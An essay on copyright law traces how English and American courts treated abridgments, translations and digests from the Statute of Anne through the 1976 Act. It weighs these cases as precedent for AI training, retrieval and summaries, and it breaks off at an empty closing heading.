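# Book Abridgments, Study Guides and Digests as Legal Precedent for AI Training and AI Summaries

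## What does copyright protect, and where does an AI system copy?

Copyright is the legal right of an author, or of a publisher who has bought the right, to control the copying of a text, a picture or a piece of music. Someone who abridges a long history takes something from the historian but also does real work. For about three centuries, almost as long as copyright has existed, judges have had to decide whether the result is a new book or a copy. Generative AI has revived the question. This software writes text or makes pictures after its developers have trained it on enormous numbers of existing works. Authors and publishers have sued developers for copying books and articles to build these systems, and in some cases over the summaries that the systems produce.

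The old cases on abridgments, study guides, news abstracts and digests of court decisions may be useful precedents for AI, depending on what copyright covers and when an AI system makes copies.

### What the owner controls

In the United States, the Copyright Act of 1976 gives the owner of a work several exclusive rights. The two that matter most for shortened versions are the right "to reproduce the copyrighted work" and the right "to prepare derivative works". Section 101 of *Title 17—Copyrights*, published by the US government's govinfo service, defines a derivative work as one "based upon one or more preexisting works". Its examples include translations, film versions, and "abridgment, condensation, or any other form" in which somebody has "recast, transformed, or adapted" the original. An American defendant therefore has to argue that a particular text takes too little protected material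 to count, or that a defence excuses it, because abridgments as a class fall within the author's control.

In its report on the Act, which govinfo prints beneath the statute, the House committee explained that an infringing derivative work must "incorporate a portion of the copyrighted work in some form", and that a detailed commentary on a work would not normally infringe. This distinction matters a good deal for study guides. A commentary and an abridgment of the same novel can be the same length, but they differ in how much of the novel they contain.

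Under the idea-expression distinction, copyright protects the particular way an author expressed something and leaves facts and ideas free for everyone to use. For example, anyone may write a novel about a castaway who learns to live alone on an island, but they may not copy the dialogue or detailed scenes from someone else's castaway novel while it is still in copyright.

Sometimes an idea can't be separated from its expression. For example, there are only a few short ways to write that a contract needs an offer and an acceptance. If the first few writers could each own one of them, together they would soon own the legal rule itself. Courts call this merger, and they don't protect such expression.

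To prove infringement, an owner must show a valid copyright and the copying of original elements. The copying need not be word for word. The House committee wrote that even "wide departures or variations" infringe if the copyist takes the author's expression and not merely the ideas. The usual test is substantial similarity, meaning that the later work took enough protected expression. A writer who rewords every sentence of a thriller but keeps each scene and exchange in its original order has probably infringed, while one who only reports in a sentence that the thriller is about a kidnapped judge has not. Most summaries fall between these examples, and no fixed percentage of copying determines whether they infringe.

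### Fair use

A defendant who did take protected expression can still plead fair use, a US defence that grew out of English abridgment cases, on the account in Matthew Sag's *Fair Use*. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3*, a report on AI training that came out in a pre-publication version in May 2025, the Office points out that the defendant carries the burden of proof. Section 107 of the Act lists four factors for the judge to weigh:

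1. "the purpose and character of the use", including whether it is commercial or for nonprofit education;
2. "the nature of the copyrighted work", where a novel usually gets stronger protection than a work of fact;
3. "the amount and substantiality of the portion used", compared with the whole work;
4. the effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

There is no formula for weighing the fair use factors. In its notes on section 107, also on govinfo, the House committee wrote that "no generally applicable definition is possible" and that each case must be decided on its own facts. It repeated some examples that the head of the Copyright Office had given in 1961, including "summary of an address or article, with brief quotations, in a news report". That example gives some support to people who summarise the news, but the committee offered it as an illustration of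 what courts might allow, and it had a reporter's paragraph in mind.

Much of the argument over the first factor concerns whether a use is transformative. The Supreme Court adopted that test in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), when it sided with the rap group 2 Live Crew over its parody of a Roy Orbison song. The Court asked whether a new work merely supplants the original or "adds something new, with a further purpose or different character". Lower courts then relied heavily on this test. The law professor Jiarui Liu found that before 2023, when courts found a use transformative, they also found it fair in 94 percent of cases. Madigan uses this figure in *Generative AI and Copyright Infringement* to argue that the question of transformative use had displaced the other factors.

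In *Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Supreme Court took a narrower view of fair use. Andy Warhol had made a screenprint of the musician Prince from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, and decades later the Andy Warhol Foundation licensed the print to a magazine. The Court ruled only on that licence and did not decide whether making the print was fair. It held that a picture of Prince in a magazine had "substantially the same purpose" as Goldsmith's photograph, so the first fair use factor went against the Foundation. Justice Gorsuch added that showing the same print in a nonprofit museum, or in a book commenting on twentieth-century art, might well be different. Each use of a work must therefore be judged separately, even when the work itself is the same.

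In *Warhol*, the Court also considered the word "transformed", which Congress used in defining a derivative work. If every transformation favoured fair use, authors would lose almost all of their right over derivative works. The Court therefore held that a transformative use requires more change than is needed to make a work derivative. This weakens the fair use case for abridgments, because cutting a book to a fifth of its length changes it a great deal, but readers may want the short version for the same reason they would have wanted the long one.

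How *Warhol* applies to AI is disputed. Madigan, who argues for copyright owners, thinks the decision seriously weakened AI developers' main argument. The Copyright Office was more willing to see a new purpose in AI training. It wrote that training a general-purpose model on large and diverse data "will often be transformative" (quoted in Mondaq's *US Copyright Office Issues Part 3 Pre-Publication Report on Generative AI*), but it also warned that not every transformative use is fair use.

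### Four points at which an AI system may copy

The U.S. Copyright Office identified four points in building and running an AI system where copying occurs or may occur.

**Acquiring texts.** Developers download works, move them between storage systems, convert them to other formats and filter them, making copies at nearly every step. Much of the text comes from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Some comes from pirate collections such as Books3, a set of 196,640 books in the Pile, a well-known training dataset. Books3 came from an unauthorised file-sharing tracker. Few of those who wrote to the Office disputed that this stage involves reproduction, and deleting the files afterwards does not undo that reproduction. The Office noted that developers sometimes abridge or rewrite texts while preparing them, which may also involve the right to make derivative works, even though no reader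 sees these versions.

**Training.** To train a model, developers copy the dataset onto fast storage and load it in batches. They run each batch through the model and adjust its weights, the long lists of numbers that determine its output, so that its predictions come closer to the examples. The batch copies may be very brief, and a copy counts under the Act only if it lasts for "more than transitory duration". Courts have drawn that line case by case. One appeals court treated software in a computer's working memory as a copy because it stayed there long enough for a technician to use it. Another held that pieces of television programming held in a buffer for 1.2 seconds or less were not copies.

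It is harder to say whether the finished weights contain the works. Models can memorise text, although developers told the Office that a model holds only statistical relationships. When Giorgio Franceschelli and colleagues gave Meta's Llama 3 model the first word of Noam Chomsky's nonsense sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", it assigned a 20 percent probability to "green" as the next word and over 90 percent to each correct word after that. General knowledge of English would not produce those probabilities, since Chomsky wrote the sentence to make no sense. Another group found that the model GPT-J 6B had memorised at least 1 percent of the Pile, a dataset of more than 200 million documents.

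The advocacy group Public Knowledge pointed out that the image model Stable Diffusion cannot hold all the pictures it was trained on, because the model takes up 4 gigabytes and the pictures take up around 80,000. A model may still retain some works nearly whole, even if it retains only a small share of its training data. The Copyright Office concluded that copying a model's weights infringes a work's copyright only if the weights retain substantial protected expression from that work.

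**Retrieval.** Many AI products look things up before they answer. If a user asks which show won the drama award at the 2024 Emmys, the assistant Claude can send a query to a search engine, load the full text of the top articles, and use them to write its reply. Other systems retrieve text from a database that the developer filled in advance. Either way, the system copies the source text, even if the reply quotes none of it. A chat product that saves conversations may also save the retrieved articles.

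**Output.** Finally, the text or picture a user receives may reproduce protected expression. The Copyright Office cites near-exact copies of film stills and of passages from news stories. It also cites a complaint by the publisher of *The Wall Street Journal* that includes examples of verbatim text and detailed summaries. Developers install filters to block such output, but users sometimes get around them.

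An abridger clearly shares the output stage with an AI system, because she publishes a text that a judge can compare with the original. She also has to get hold of the book, but she can buy or borrow it without making a copy. Reading it doesn't make a copy either, because Congress defined copies as "material objects" and nobody treats a reader's memory as one. Retrieval has a fair counterpart in the abridger who works with the book open on her desk, except that the machine duplicates the pages and she only looks at them. Training has the weakest counterpart, which is having read a great deal, because that leaves nothing anyone could copy onto another computer. Lawyers turn to a separate set of cases, on "intermediate copying", for copies that stay inside a technical process.

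### How far a ruling reaches

Most AI copyright cases are young, and a headline about a ruling often leaves out how early it came.

When a defendant moves to dismiss a suit, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a legal wrong. In 2023 the judge in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by authors over Llama, called it "nonsensical" to claim that the models themselves were infringing derivative works. In 2024 the judge in *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a suit by visual artists, let a claim go forward on the theory that protected elements of their pictures remained inside the model. The rulings differ mostly because the complaints differed. The authors had not alleged that Llama could output copies of their books, while the artists had alleged more about how the defendants' products worked. Neither ruling established what was inside a model, since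 both judges were assuming that the allegations were true.

Summary judgment comes later, once the parties have exchanged evidence. A judge may then decide all or part of the case without a trial if no material fact is in dispute. *Kadrey* reached that stage in June 2025, as did *Bartz v. Anthropic*, another suit by authors. In *Training on Trial*, Bruni counted nearly a hundred active US suits against generative AI developers in March 2026, and only these two had produced a ruling on the merits. Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, reports eight new AI suits in that month alone. Both judges held that training was fair use on the evidence before them. The *Kadrey* plaintiffs lost for lack of evidence, however, and the judge suggested that authors with better proof of harm to their market might win.

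On September 29, 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld a trial judge's summary judgment against Ross Intelligence, a company that had used material from the legal database Westlaw to train a rival search tool. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, expects the reasoning to cause trouble for generative AI companies too. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz*, but a settlement creates no precedent.

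An appeals court's decision binds the federal trial courts in its region, so trial judges in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware must follow the Third Circuit. Judges in California and New York may find its reasoning persuasive or ignore it. Supreme Court decisions bind every court, which is why *Campbell* and *Warhol* come up in nearly every fair use argument. A trial judge's ruling binds only the parties, so judges in the same district can disagree, as the judges in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* did about pirated books and market harm within days of each other.

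Even a binding decision controls only the question the court decided. On other questions, lawyers argue by analogy that the new case resembles the earlier one in the respects that matter and should be decided the same way. No judge who ruled on a printed abridgment decided anything about a language model, and eighteenth-century English rulings do not bind American courts even on printed books. An abridgment ruling can carry weight in an AI case only if a judge accepts that a model, or its output, resembles an abridgment in the ways that led the earlier court to its result.

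## Why did English courts allow abridgments?

Parliament passed the first copyright act, the Statute of Anne, in 1710 "for the Encouragement of Learning". An author, or a bookseller who had bought the author's rights, got "the sole liberty of printing and reprinting" a new book for fourteen years, and for fourteen more if the author was still alive when the first term ended. The Act had no rule on shortened, translated or otherwise altered versions. Over the following decades, judges in the Court of Chancery, which could order a publisher to stop selling a book, supplied a rule by treating a genuine abridgment as a new book.

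### A gap in the Statute of Anne

Abridgments were already controversial in 1710. In 1704, Daniel Defoe had called for a law against "press-piracy", a term he used both for reprinting a book in small type on bad paper to undercut the original and for paying a hack to condense a twenty-shilling volume into a four-shilling summary. Defoe complained that buyers would believe they were getting the substance of the book, and that perhaps twenty years of the author's work would go to waste. He thought that only a book's owner had the right to abridge it.

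In *The Statute of Anne and the Great Abridgement Swindle*, Deazley (2010) suggests that Parliament may have left abridgments out of the 1710 Act on purpose, though he admits that nobody can be certain. He examined the royal privileges of Queen Anne's reign, each of which gave one person the sole right to print a particular book. Seven of the twenty-five expressly forbade abridgments, translations or both, so people who wanted such a ban evidently knew how to write one. In 1737, after lobbying by London booksellers, the House of Commons considered a bill to ban unauthorised abridgments and translations for three years after a book came out. The bill failed, but it suggests some doubt that the 1710 Act already banned them. Another historian, R. M. Wiles, put the omission down to an oversight.

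Publishers went on abridging in the meantime. *Robinson Crusoe* came out in 1719, and within weeks Thomas Cox was selling a shortened version. Defoe's publisher, William Taylor, complained in a newspaper advertisement that Cox had tacked together "some scattered passages" and got the author's meaning wrong. Taylor threatened to prosecute, but no record shows that he did.

### "Not the same book"

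Abridgers' best argument came from an early case about a translation. In 1721 William Chetwood and Richard Franklin were preparing an English version of a Latin treatise by Thomas Burnet, and Burnet's brother sued to stop them. Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on Burnet v. Chetwood (1721)*, relates from the court records that they called a translation "not the same book". They argued that the Act restrained the mechanical business of printing, whereas a translator needs skill and "clothes the sense in his own style and expressions".

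Lord Chancellor Macclesfield, who headed the court, agreed that the Act did not forbid translations. He still stopped Chetwood and Franklin's translation because the book contained "strange notions", which he thought would do little harm in Latin, where only the learned could read them. His reasoning survives only in a report that John Merivale printed in 1818, almost a century later, so the wording may not be exact.

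Samuel Johnson made a much fuller argument for abridgers in 1739, when he was working for Edward Cave, whose *Gentleman's Magazine* reprinted and condensed other people's writing every month. The owners of a religious work by Joseph Trapp had sued Cave for printing extracts from it, and Johnson wrote an essay in Cave's defence, which *Commentary on Gyles v. Wilcox (1741)* quotes at length (Deazley, 2008). Johnson conceded that an abridgment might reduce the owner's profits, but he thought the public gained more than the owner lost. Busy people and poorer people would learn from a short book when they would never get through the long one. Few readers, for example, would buy forty-four large volumes of the Royal Society's *Transactions*. He also asked why it should be a crime to reduce the sales of one book when a general textbook condenses many specialist works and makes all of them less necessary.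 Authors now make a similar complaint about AI models, which draw on many books and may compete with all of them.

Johnson's argument from custom was weaker. He wrote that nobody had gone to Chancery over the abridgments of Gilbert Burnet's *History of the Reformation* and Clarendon's *History of the Rebellion*. But Burnet had abridged his own book, and Oxford University, which published Clarendon, objected to an abridgment of his first volume by obtaining a royal privilege in 1703 that forbade further abridgments.

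Cave said that he had condensed thirty of Trapp's roughly sixty-nine pages into three and a half, but Lord Chancellor Hardwicke found his plea insufficient, and the case then petered out. Hardwicke may have suspected that Cave meant to print the whole work in instalments. Alexander (2010), in *All Change for the Digital Economy*, interprets Chancery suits of this period as attempts by established booksellers to fight off newcomers. That fits Cave, who had launched his magazine only eight years before.

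### Gyles v. Wilcox

In 1736 the bookseller Fletcher Gyles and two partners published Sir Matthew Hale's *Pleas of the Crown*, a two-volume treatise on criminal law. John Wilcox, a rival, hired the barrister Theodore Barlow to abridge it for students. Barlow aimed at no more than a quarter of Hale's length and cut much of the history. According to Wikipedia's *Gyles v Wilcox*, the defence lawyers compared the 275 sheets of the original with 35 in the abridgment, which would make Barlow's book about an eighth as long. (A sheet was a large piece of paper folded into several pages.) They added that Barlow had left out whole chapters and written some new ones.

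In an opinion given in March 1741, Hardwicke refused to read the Statute of Anne narrowly. The defence had argued that he should because the Act created a monopoly. In his view, the Act secured authors' property as "some recompence for their pains and labour", and a publisher could not escape it with a few cosmetic changes. A book "colourably shortened", meaning shortened only for show, was "a mere evasion of the statute".

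Hardwicke then limited this principle. He said a "real and fair abridgement" might "with great propriety be called a new book", because it showed the abridger's own "invention, learning and judgment". Many such books were "extremely useful", although some did harm by mistaking or cutting short the author's meaning.

According to a second, more concrete report of Hardwicke's opinion, which the online case note *Gyles v Wilcox, Nutt and Barrow* quotes, the court treated a later book as the same book if it differed only by "reducing or shortning the Stile" or by leaving out some of the words. Hardwicke had heard a similar case, *Read v. Hodges*, the year before. James Hodges had turned a three-volume life of Peter the Great into one volume, and the publisher of the original complained that he had kept almost the same words and only dropped some public documents. Hardwicke blocked Hodges's book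 until a full hearing, which never took place, and later called the book "an evasive abridgment".

Accounts of how *Gyles* ended contradict each other. Wikipedia's *Gyles v Wilcox* says Hardwicke ruled that Barlow's book was not a true abridgment, while the case note records only that Gyles's application failed. Deazley, who worked from the original Chancery records, found that Wilcox won. Hardwicke didn't decide the question himself because he thought reading both books "would be hardly proper for him to do". He sent it to a court official and two lawyers and kept the abridgment off the market in the meantime. Barlow's book was found to be a fair abridgment, and the court lifted the injunction. Sag's *Fair Use History* gives the same ending. The temporary ban probably explains why some people think Gyles won.

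### Rasselas and Captain Cook

Twenty years later, in *Dodsley v. Kinnersley* (1761), the owners of one of Johnson's own books, the tale *Rasselas*, sued Kinnersley for publishing a shortened version in the *Grand Magazine of Magazines*. Sir Thomas Clarke, the Master of the Rolls and another senior Chancery judge, refused to stop him. "No certain line can be drawn", he said, so each case had to depend on its own circumstances. Kinnersley did not appear to have taken even a tenth of the first volume. But Clarke relied mainly on the fact that Johnson's publishers had already placed their own abridgment in the *London Chronicle*. If theirs did not hurt the book, he could not see how Kinnersley's would. He even thought an abstract might work as an advertisement.

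*Strahan v. Newbery* (1774) involved much more money. The publisher Strahan had paid John Hawkesworth £6,000 to write the official account of Captain Cook's first voyage. Legal History Blog's *Leeming on Hawkesworth's Voyages* (2007) links the size of that advance to English law, which recognised perpetual copyright from 1769 until the House of Lords decided *Donaldson v. Becket* in 1774. Newbery then published a much cheaper abridgment of Hawkesworth's three volumes. The court granted Strahan an injunction in 1773 without hearing Newbery's side, and later lifted it.

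Lord Chancellor Apsley ruled for Newbery after calling in the judge William Blackstone to help him. He described abridging as "an act of understanding" that made a large work cheaper and more convenient. When an abridger cut "unnecessary and uninteresting circumstances", he said, the result was "an allowable and meritorious work".

This is the most generous of the English rulings, but there are reasons to be wary of it. *Cook and the (Literary) Pirates* (Alexander and Leeming, 2022) points out that the legal historian Holdsworth thought Apsley the one Lord Chancellor of the century "whose ability was obviously inadequate". The printed report of the case also came from Strahan, the losing party, who left his name off and called it "Anonymous".

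The ruling did not fully protect abridgers. When George Kearsley published a cheap version of the account of Cook's third voyage in 1784, a different Lord Chancellor, Thurlow, ordered him to stop until he had filed an answer. Stockdale, who was selling another abridgment of the same account in monthly parts, escaped because the publisher who sued him did not own the copyright. Stockdale and his partners had sold 54,000 copies by December.

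### What the judges looked for

The abridger's work mattered in nearly all of these cases. Macclesfield credited the translator's "care and pains", Hardwicke looked for learning and judgment, and Apsley praised the understanding needed to abridge a book well. All three judges were thinking of a person who had read the book and decided what to leave out. Anyone who relies on these cases in an AI case will have to explain whether a machine does anything comparable.

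Hardwicke and Apsley also cared about usefulness, which fit the Act's purpose of encouraging learning. But usefulness can't have been enough on its own, because a cheap reprint of the whole of Hale would also have been useful to students, and nobody doubted that a reprint like that would infringe.

The amount taken did not give the judges a reliable rule, and they seem to have cared more about how someone had shortened a book than by how much. Barlow's book was about an eighth as long as Hale's and passed, but Cave shrank his source much further and failed to satisfy Hardwicke. Hodges cut three volumes to one, but the complaint against him was that he kept the author's own words.

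The judges were least consistent about lost sales. In *Dodsley*, Clarke relied on the absence of harm. Apsley allowed Newbery's abridgment even though it competed directly with Hawkesworth's expensive book, and Alexander and Leeming think abridgments were one reason Hawkesworth's volumes sold poorly. In *Donaldson v. Becket*, Chief Baron Smythe accepted that abridgments deprived authors of "the fruits" of their labours but still called them "allowable". In an American court today, that loss of sales would weigh against fair use.

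### An early form of fair use?

Historians disagree about how to interpret these decisions. Matthew Sag argues that fair use began with them, a century before *Folsom v. Marsh* (1841), the American decision that most accounts start from. He considers fair use part of copyright's "original architecture" rather than a modern exception. He also thinks the freedom to abridge and authors' rights grew together, because once Hardwicke had read the Act broadly enough to cover near-copies, he needed a limit, and he used fair abridgment as that limit. At least two American federal courts have drawn on this history, including the Ninth Circuit in 2012.

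Deazley is less sure that Hardwicke's ruling helped abridgers. If the Act covered only reprinting, they were already free to abridge. He takes up Robert Burrell and Allison Coleman's argument that the courts started from the uncontroversial proposition that trivial changes don't make a new book, and used it to extend copyright well beyond reprinting. Deazley calls this a possible "judicial sleight of hand". On this reading, Wilcox won his case, but the ruling left abridgers as a group worse off because each of them had to pass a test from then on. Deazley also offers the opposite reading, in which Hardwicke followed the letter and spirit of the Act, and he doesn't choose between them.

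Deazley also acknowledges that we know little about how *Gyles* affected the book trade. William St Clair, a historian of reading, dates the sharp rise in abridgments to the years after *Donaldson*. Deazley asks why, if St Clair is right, *Gyles* did not cause that rise thirty years earlier.

Sag and Deazley both accept that Hardwicke may have enlarged authors' rights, so they disagree less than it first appears. The enlargement probably began before him. In the first known suit under the Act, *Tonson v. Baker* (1710), the plaintiff won a temporary order against a book that he admitted was not identical to his own, only the "Same in Substance & Effect".

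Hardwicke's words support Deazley's view of the doctrine's legal form. Hardwicke treated a fair abridgment as a different book and "therefore to be out of the Act", so it needed no defence like fair use. Sag is more convincing on method. Clarke insisted on the circumstances of each case and considered how much Kinnersley took and whether it hurt sales, much as American judges do when they apply the four fair use factors. American courts seem to have inherited these questions from the English judges. Patry (2005), in *Fair Use and Fair Abridgment*, also sees a resemblance between Clarke's language and modern copyright law, but he adds that a fair abridgment would now count as an infringing derivative work.

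### The Copyright Act 1911

In the early nineteenth century, English judges were still willing to let one writer use another's work. In *Cary v. Kearsley*, Lord Ellenborough said he would not "put manacles on science" and that a man "may fairly adopt part of the work of another". But he was talking about borrowing a part for a good purpose, an idea that later cases on quotation and criticism developed. That idea did not depend on treating a whole shortened book as new.

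Opinion was also turning against abridgers. The legal scholar David Vaver, whom Deazley quotes, connects the change with writing becoming a respectable way to earn a living, which made an author's lost royalties harder to dismiss. The American lawyer George Ticknor Curtis rejected the English rule in 1847. He argued that an author owned a book's language, arrangement, facts and even ideas "as far as their identity can be traced", which is more than copyright covers today. The novelist and playwright Charles Reade denounced "the abridgement swindle" in 1860 and called *Strahan* "idiotic and inhuman". Walter Copinger also called the rule in *Gyles* "very unreasonable" in his 1870 treatise on copyright.

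The legal historian Oren Bracha sees a similar change in nineteenth-century America. According to the summary in Duke University Libraries' *How fair use was born*, judges moved from asking how useful a new work was to readers towards protecting the market value of the original in all its forms. Bracha thinks fair use contributed to this expansion of copyright, which is a less flattering account of the doctrine's origins than Sag's.

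The Copyright Act 1911 brought abridgments under copyright owners' control in Britain by giving owners the sole right to reproduce "the work or any substantial part thereof in any material form whatsoever". It also gave them control over translations, a right Macclesfield had found they lacked in 1721. In place of the judges' open-ended tests, the Act allowed "fair dealing" for "private study, research, criticism, review, or newspaper summary". Sag observes in *The Lost Tradition of Fair Use in English and Colonial Copyright Law* that England and its former colonies still work with this much narrower idea. A publisher could no longer defend a student's edition of someone else's new treatise by showing the skill that went into shortening it, though a newspaper that summarised the treatise could still plead fair dealing.

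## How did American law give abridgments to the author?

Congress passed its first copyright act in May 1790 and modeled it closely on the Statute of Anne. Its title, reprinted in *Copyright Enactments Prior to the 1909 Act*, begins with the same words, "An Act for the encouragement of learning". The act gave authors the sole right to print, reprint, publish and sell their books but, like the English statute, did not mention abridgments. American judges applied the English rule that a fair abridgment was a new book. Congress did not give authors control over abridgments until 1909, after judges had already made the English rule much harder to use.

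### Washington's letters

Between 1834 and 1837 Jared Sparks, a minister and editor, published George Washington's writings in twelve volumes, including his own biography of Washington. In 1840 another minister, Charles Upham, published a two-volume *Life of Washington* in a series for Massachusetts school libraries. Upham told the story in Washington's own words, printing his letters and speeches with short linking passages. Sparks and his publishers sued.

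The case, *Folsom v. Marsh* (1841), came before the federal Circuit Court in Massachusetts. Justice Joseph Story heard it, since Supreme Court justices also sat in the circuit courts at that time. Story had ties to both sides. Bracha (2008) recounts in *Commentary on Folsom v. Marsh (1841)* that Story had helped Sparks ask Washington's heir for the papers, and that Sparks had thanked him in the book's introduction. The defendants had published one of Story's own books in the same school series.

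A court official compared the two works. Sparks's ran to 6,763 pages and Upham's to 866. He found that 353 of Upham's pages were identical to passages in Sparks, and that Sparks had been the first to publish 319 of those. The copied pages amounted to about 5 percent of Sparks's work and about 41 percent of Upham's.

Upham's lawyer argued that Washington had meant his papers for public use. Sparks himself had told Story in 1826 that Washington's public papers were "the property of the nation". Story now held that the writer of a letter owns the copyright in it, and that Sparks had acquired an interest in Washington's copyright through the family. Congress had since bought the manuscripts for $25,000, but subject to that copyright.

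The defence also claimed a right to select from and abridge an earlier book in making a new one, and Story called this "the real hinge of the whole controversy". He accepted that a fair abridgment did not infringe, but he required "real, substantial condensation of the materials" along with "intellectual labor and judgment", and ruled out "the facile use of the scissors". Upham had reprinted whole letters, so his book was not an abridgment. Story said a genuine abridgment "might have admitted of a very different consideration".

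He then set out what judges should consider when someone uses part of another's work:

- the "nature and objects" of what the second writer selected;
- how much the second writer took, and how valuable it was;
- how far the use might hurt the original's sales or profits, or "supersede the objects" for which people wanted it.

These correspond fairly well to purpose, amount and market effect, three of the four fair use factors in today's statute. The remaining factor, the nature of the copyrighted work, has no clear counterpart in Story's sentence. He didn't use the phrase "fair use" either.

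Story spent little time applying his own test. He wrote that the letters gave Upham's book its "essential value", and that if Upham could take 319 of them, a second bookseller could take five hundred and a third a thousand, until nothing remained of Sparks's copyright. The official had actually counted 319 pages, not letters, and Bracha notes that the mistake also appears in the injunction. Judges still reason this way under the fourth factor when they ask what would happen if many people did what the defendant did.

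Bracha thinks Story repeated the old rules while removing the basis for them. Story focused on the first writer's loss, whereas earlier judges had asked what the second writer contributed. The opinion supports this reading. Story conceded that Upham had produced "an exceedingly valuable book" but said that this was "no answer to the difficulty", whereas Lord Chancellor Apsley had treated an abridgment's usefulness as a strong point in its favour. For more than a century, American judges cited *Folsom* mostly on what counts as infringement. It became a leading fair use case only in the second half of the twentieth century, and in *Campbell* the Supreme Court treated it as the foundation of the doctrine.

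### McLean's reluctant ruling

Story died in 1845. Two years later, his executors were in court over James Holcombe's shortened version of Story's *Commentaries on Equity Jurisprudence*, which reduced the 1,856 pages to 348 for students. In *Story v. Holcombe* (1847), a court official told the Circuit Court in Ohio that Holcombe's book was a fair abridgment.

Justice John McLean would have liked to hold that every unauthorised abridgment infringes. He only partly accepted what abridgers had always said, that a cheap short version sells to people who would never buy the long one, because many people who could afford the original would settle for the abridgment. He pointed out that law libraries were full of abridgments and digests, which often stopped lawyers from buying the full works. He also compared books with patented machines. A cheaper machine that works on the same principle infringes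 the patent, and he saw no reason to treat a cheaper book differently. But English and American courts had long followed the opposite rule, and he yielded to it "more as a principle of law, than a rule of reason or justice".

To decide what the rule covered, McLean distinguished abridgments, which restate the author's views in condensed language, from compilations, which copy extracts. About 900 of the roughly 2,000 lines in Holcombe's first hundred pages were copied from Story's treatise, so McLean classed that part as a compilation and found that it infringed, even though the copied lines made up only a sixtieth of the treatise. Holcombe had used his own words in the rest of the book, and McLean let it stand under "a liberal construction of an abridgment". The injunction covered only the first hundred pages.

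Under McLean's distinction, an abridger had to follow the original's arrangement and convey "substantially the same knowledge", and stayed within the law even if the original lost sales. Oddly, a compiler who did the same things infringed, and so did a reviewer whose extracts conveyed the same knowledge as the book. The rule for reviewers resembles modern fair use, but in 1847 the right to abridge was separate and more generous, and the two rules treated lost sales in opposite ways.

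### *Uncle Tom's Cabin* in German

Harriet Beecher Stowe's novel sold more than 300,000 copies in its first year, and she paid for a German translation to reach immigrant readers. On January 1, 1853, a few weeks before hers was due, the Philadelphia publisher F. W. Thomas began printing a different translation in his newspaper, *Die Freie Presse*.

In *Stowe v. Thomas* (1853), Stowe's lawyers argued that a translator tries to reproduce everything an author wrote, down to the shades of meaning, and that a more skilled translator takes more of it. Thomas's lawyers agreed that he had taken everything but denied that he had made a copy. They argued that a printer can reprint a book without reading it, but nobody can translate or abridge a book without reading it. That assumption was safe in 1853 but is less safe now that software can translate and abridge books.

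Justice Robert Grier ruled for Thomas. He reasoned that a "copy" of a book was a transcript of its language, so a German translation of an English book was not a copy. He cited the abridgment cases in support because they too depended on whether the second writer had produced a new work. He also called the comparison with patents "fallacious", although McLean had relied on it six years earlier. Grier wrote that once Stowe had published, her characters and inventions could be "used and abused by imitators, play-rights and poetasters".

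American law now follows neither judge. Anyone may restate the rules of equity that Story explained, but a dramatist can't use a living novelist's scenes and characters without permission.

While *Stowe v. Thomas* was pending, the *New York Weekly Tribune* argued that a translation should be easier to defend than an abridgment, because a translation served people who couldn't read the original, while an abridgment might compete with the original directly (quoted in Bracha, 2008, *Commentary on Stowe v. Thomas 1853*). The *Tribune* had a good point about markets, but Congress gave authors control over translations before abridgments.

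### The abridgment rule in 1869

*Lawrence v. Dana* (1869) concerned notes to a textbook, Henry Wheaton's *Elements of International Law*. William Beach Lawrence had annotated two editions without pay, and Wheaton's family had agreed not to use his notes in a new edition without his consent. Richard Henry Dana Jr. then edited the next one. The reporter's headnotes, which summarize the Massachusetts Circuit Court's decision, still include the rule that an abridgment made with "intellectual labor and judgment" does not infringe. But Dana's book was not an abridgment, and the court held that he had used Lawrence's collected facts and citations in a book with the same general purpose.

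By this time the phrase "fair use" had appeared. According to the headnotes, fair use let a later writer make some use of an earlier writer's materials, but not of his plan or arrangement. McLean had required abridgers to keep the original's arrangement. If that rule still applied, fair use could not have protected abridgments.

Lawrence's victory shrank over the following years. The court official who compared the notes did not report until 1881, and the count printed with his report lists only thirteen of Dana's 258 notes as infringing. He expected considerable overlap, since both editors had covered mostly the same years and documents. Some of Lawrence's misprinted citations reappeared in Dana's notes, which suggested copying, but the official did not treat this as conclusive because someone who had looked up a source might still leave a faulty citation uncorrected. In one note that the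 official found infringing, Dana had cited a nonexistent treaty of 1857, apparently after hastily transferring citations from Lawrence's note on the Danube.

### What Congress changed

The Copyright Act of 1870 provided that authors "may reserve the right to dramatize or to translate" their works. This overturned the result in *Stowe*, though Bracha finds the wording unclear about what an author had to do to reserve the right. In 1891 Congress removed the remaining limits on the translation right. Neither change mentioned abridgments. Bracha found little evidence of why Congress acted at all in 1870, so the omission is only weak evidence that Congress was content to leave abridgments free.

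The decisive change came in 1909, when *An Act to Amend and Consolidate the Acts Respecting Copyright* gave the owner of a literary work the exclusive right to translate it or "make any other version thereof" (Section 1(b)). Under Section 6, abridgments of copyrighted works counted as "new works" when made "with the consent of the proprietor". Hardwicke had called a fair abridgment a new book because of the learning and judgment that went into it. Congress kept his idea of a new work but required the owner's permission.

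Patry dates the general American right over derivative works from the Copyright Act of 1909, though Congress didn't announce that it was abolishing any existing rule. The House Committee on Patents (1909) wrote in *The House Report 1 on the Copyright Act of 1909* that section 1(b) had "certain new legislative features" but was "consistent with the existing law as construed by the courts". That claim of consistency is hard to reconcile with *Holcombe*. The committee may have thought the abridgment rule was no longer good law, or it may not have considered abridgments.

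The 1976 Act removed the doubt about who held the right to abridge by listing abridgments among derivative works, in a definition that *Copyright Law Revision (House Report No. 94-1476)* reprints. The Act also wrote the existing defence of fair use into the statute for the first time, and section 106 makes all the owner's rights subject to it. The right to abridge therefore belonged to the author, but fair use, set out in the next section, might excuse some unauthorized abridgments.

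### Does fair abridgment survive?

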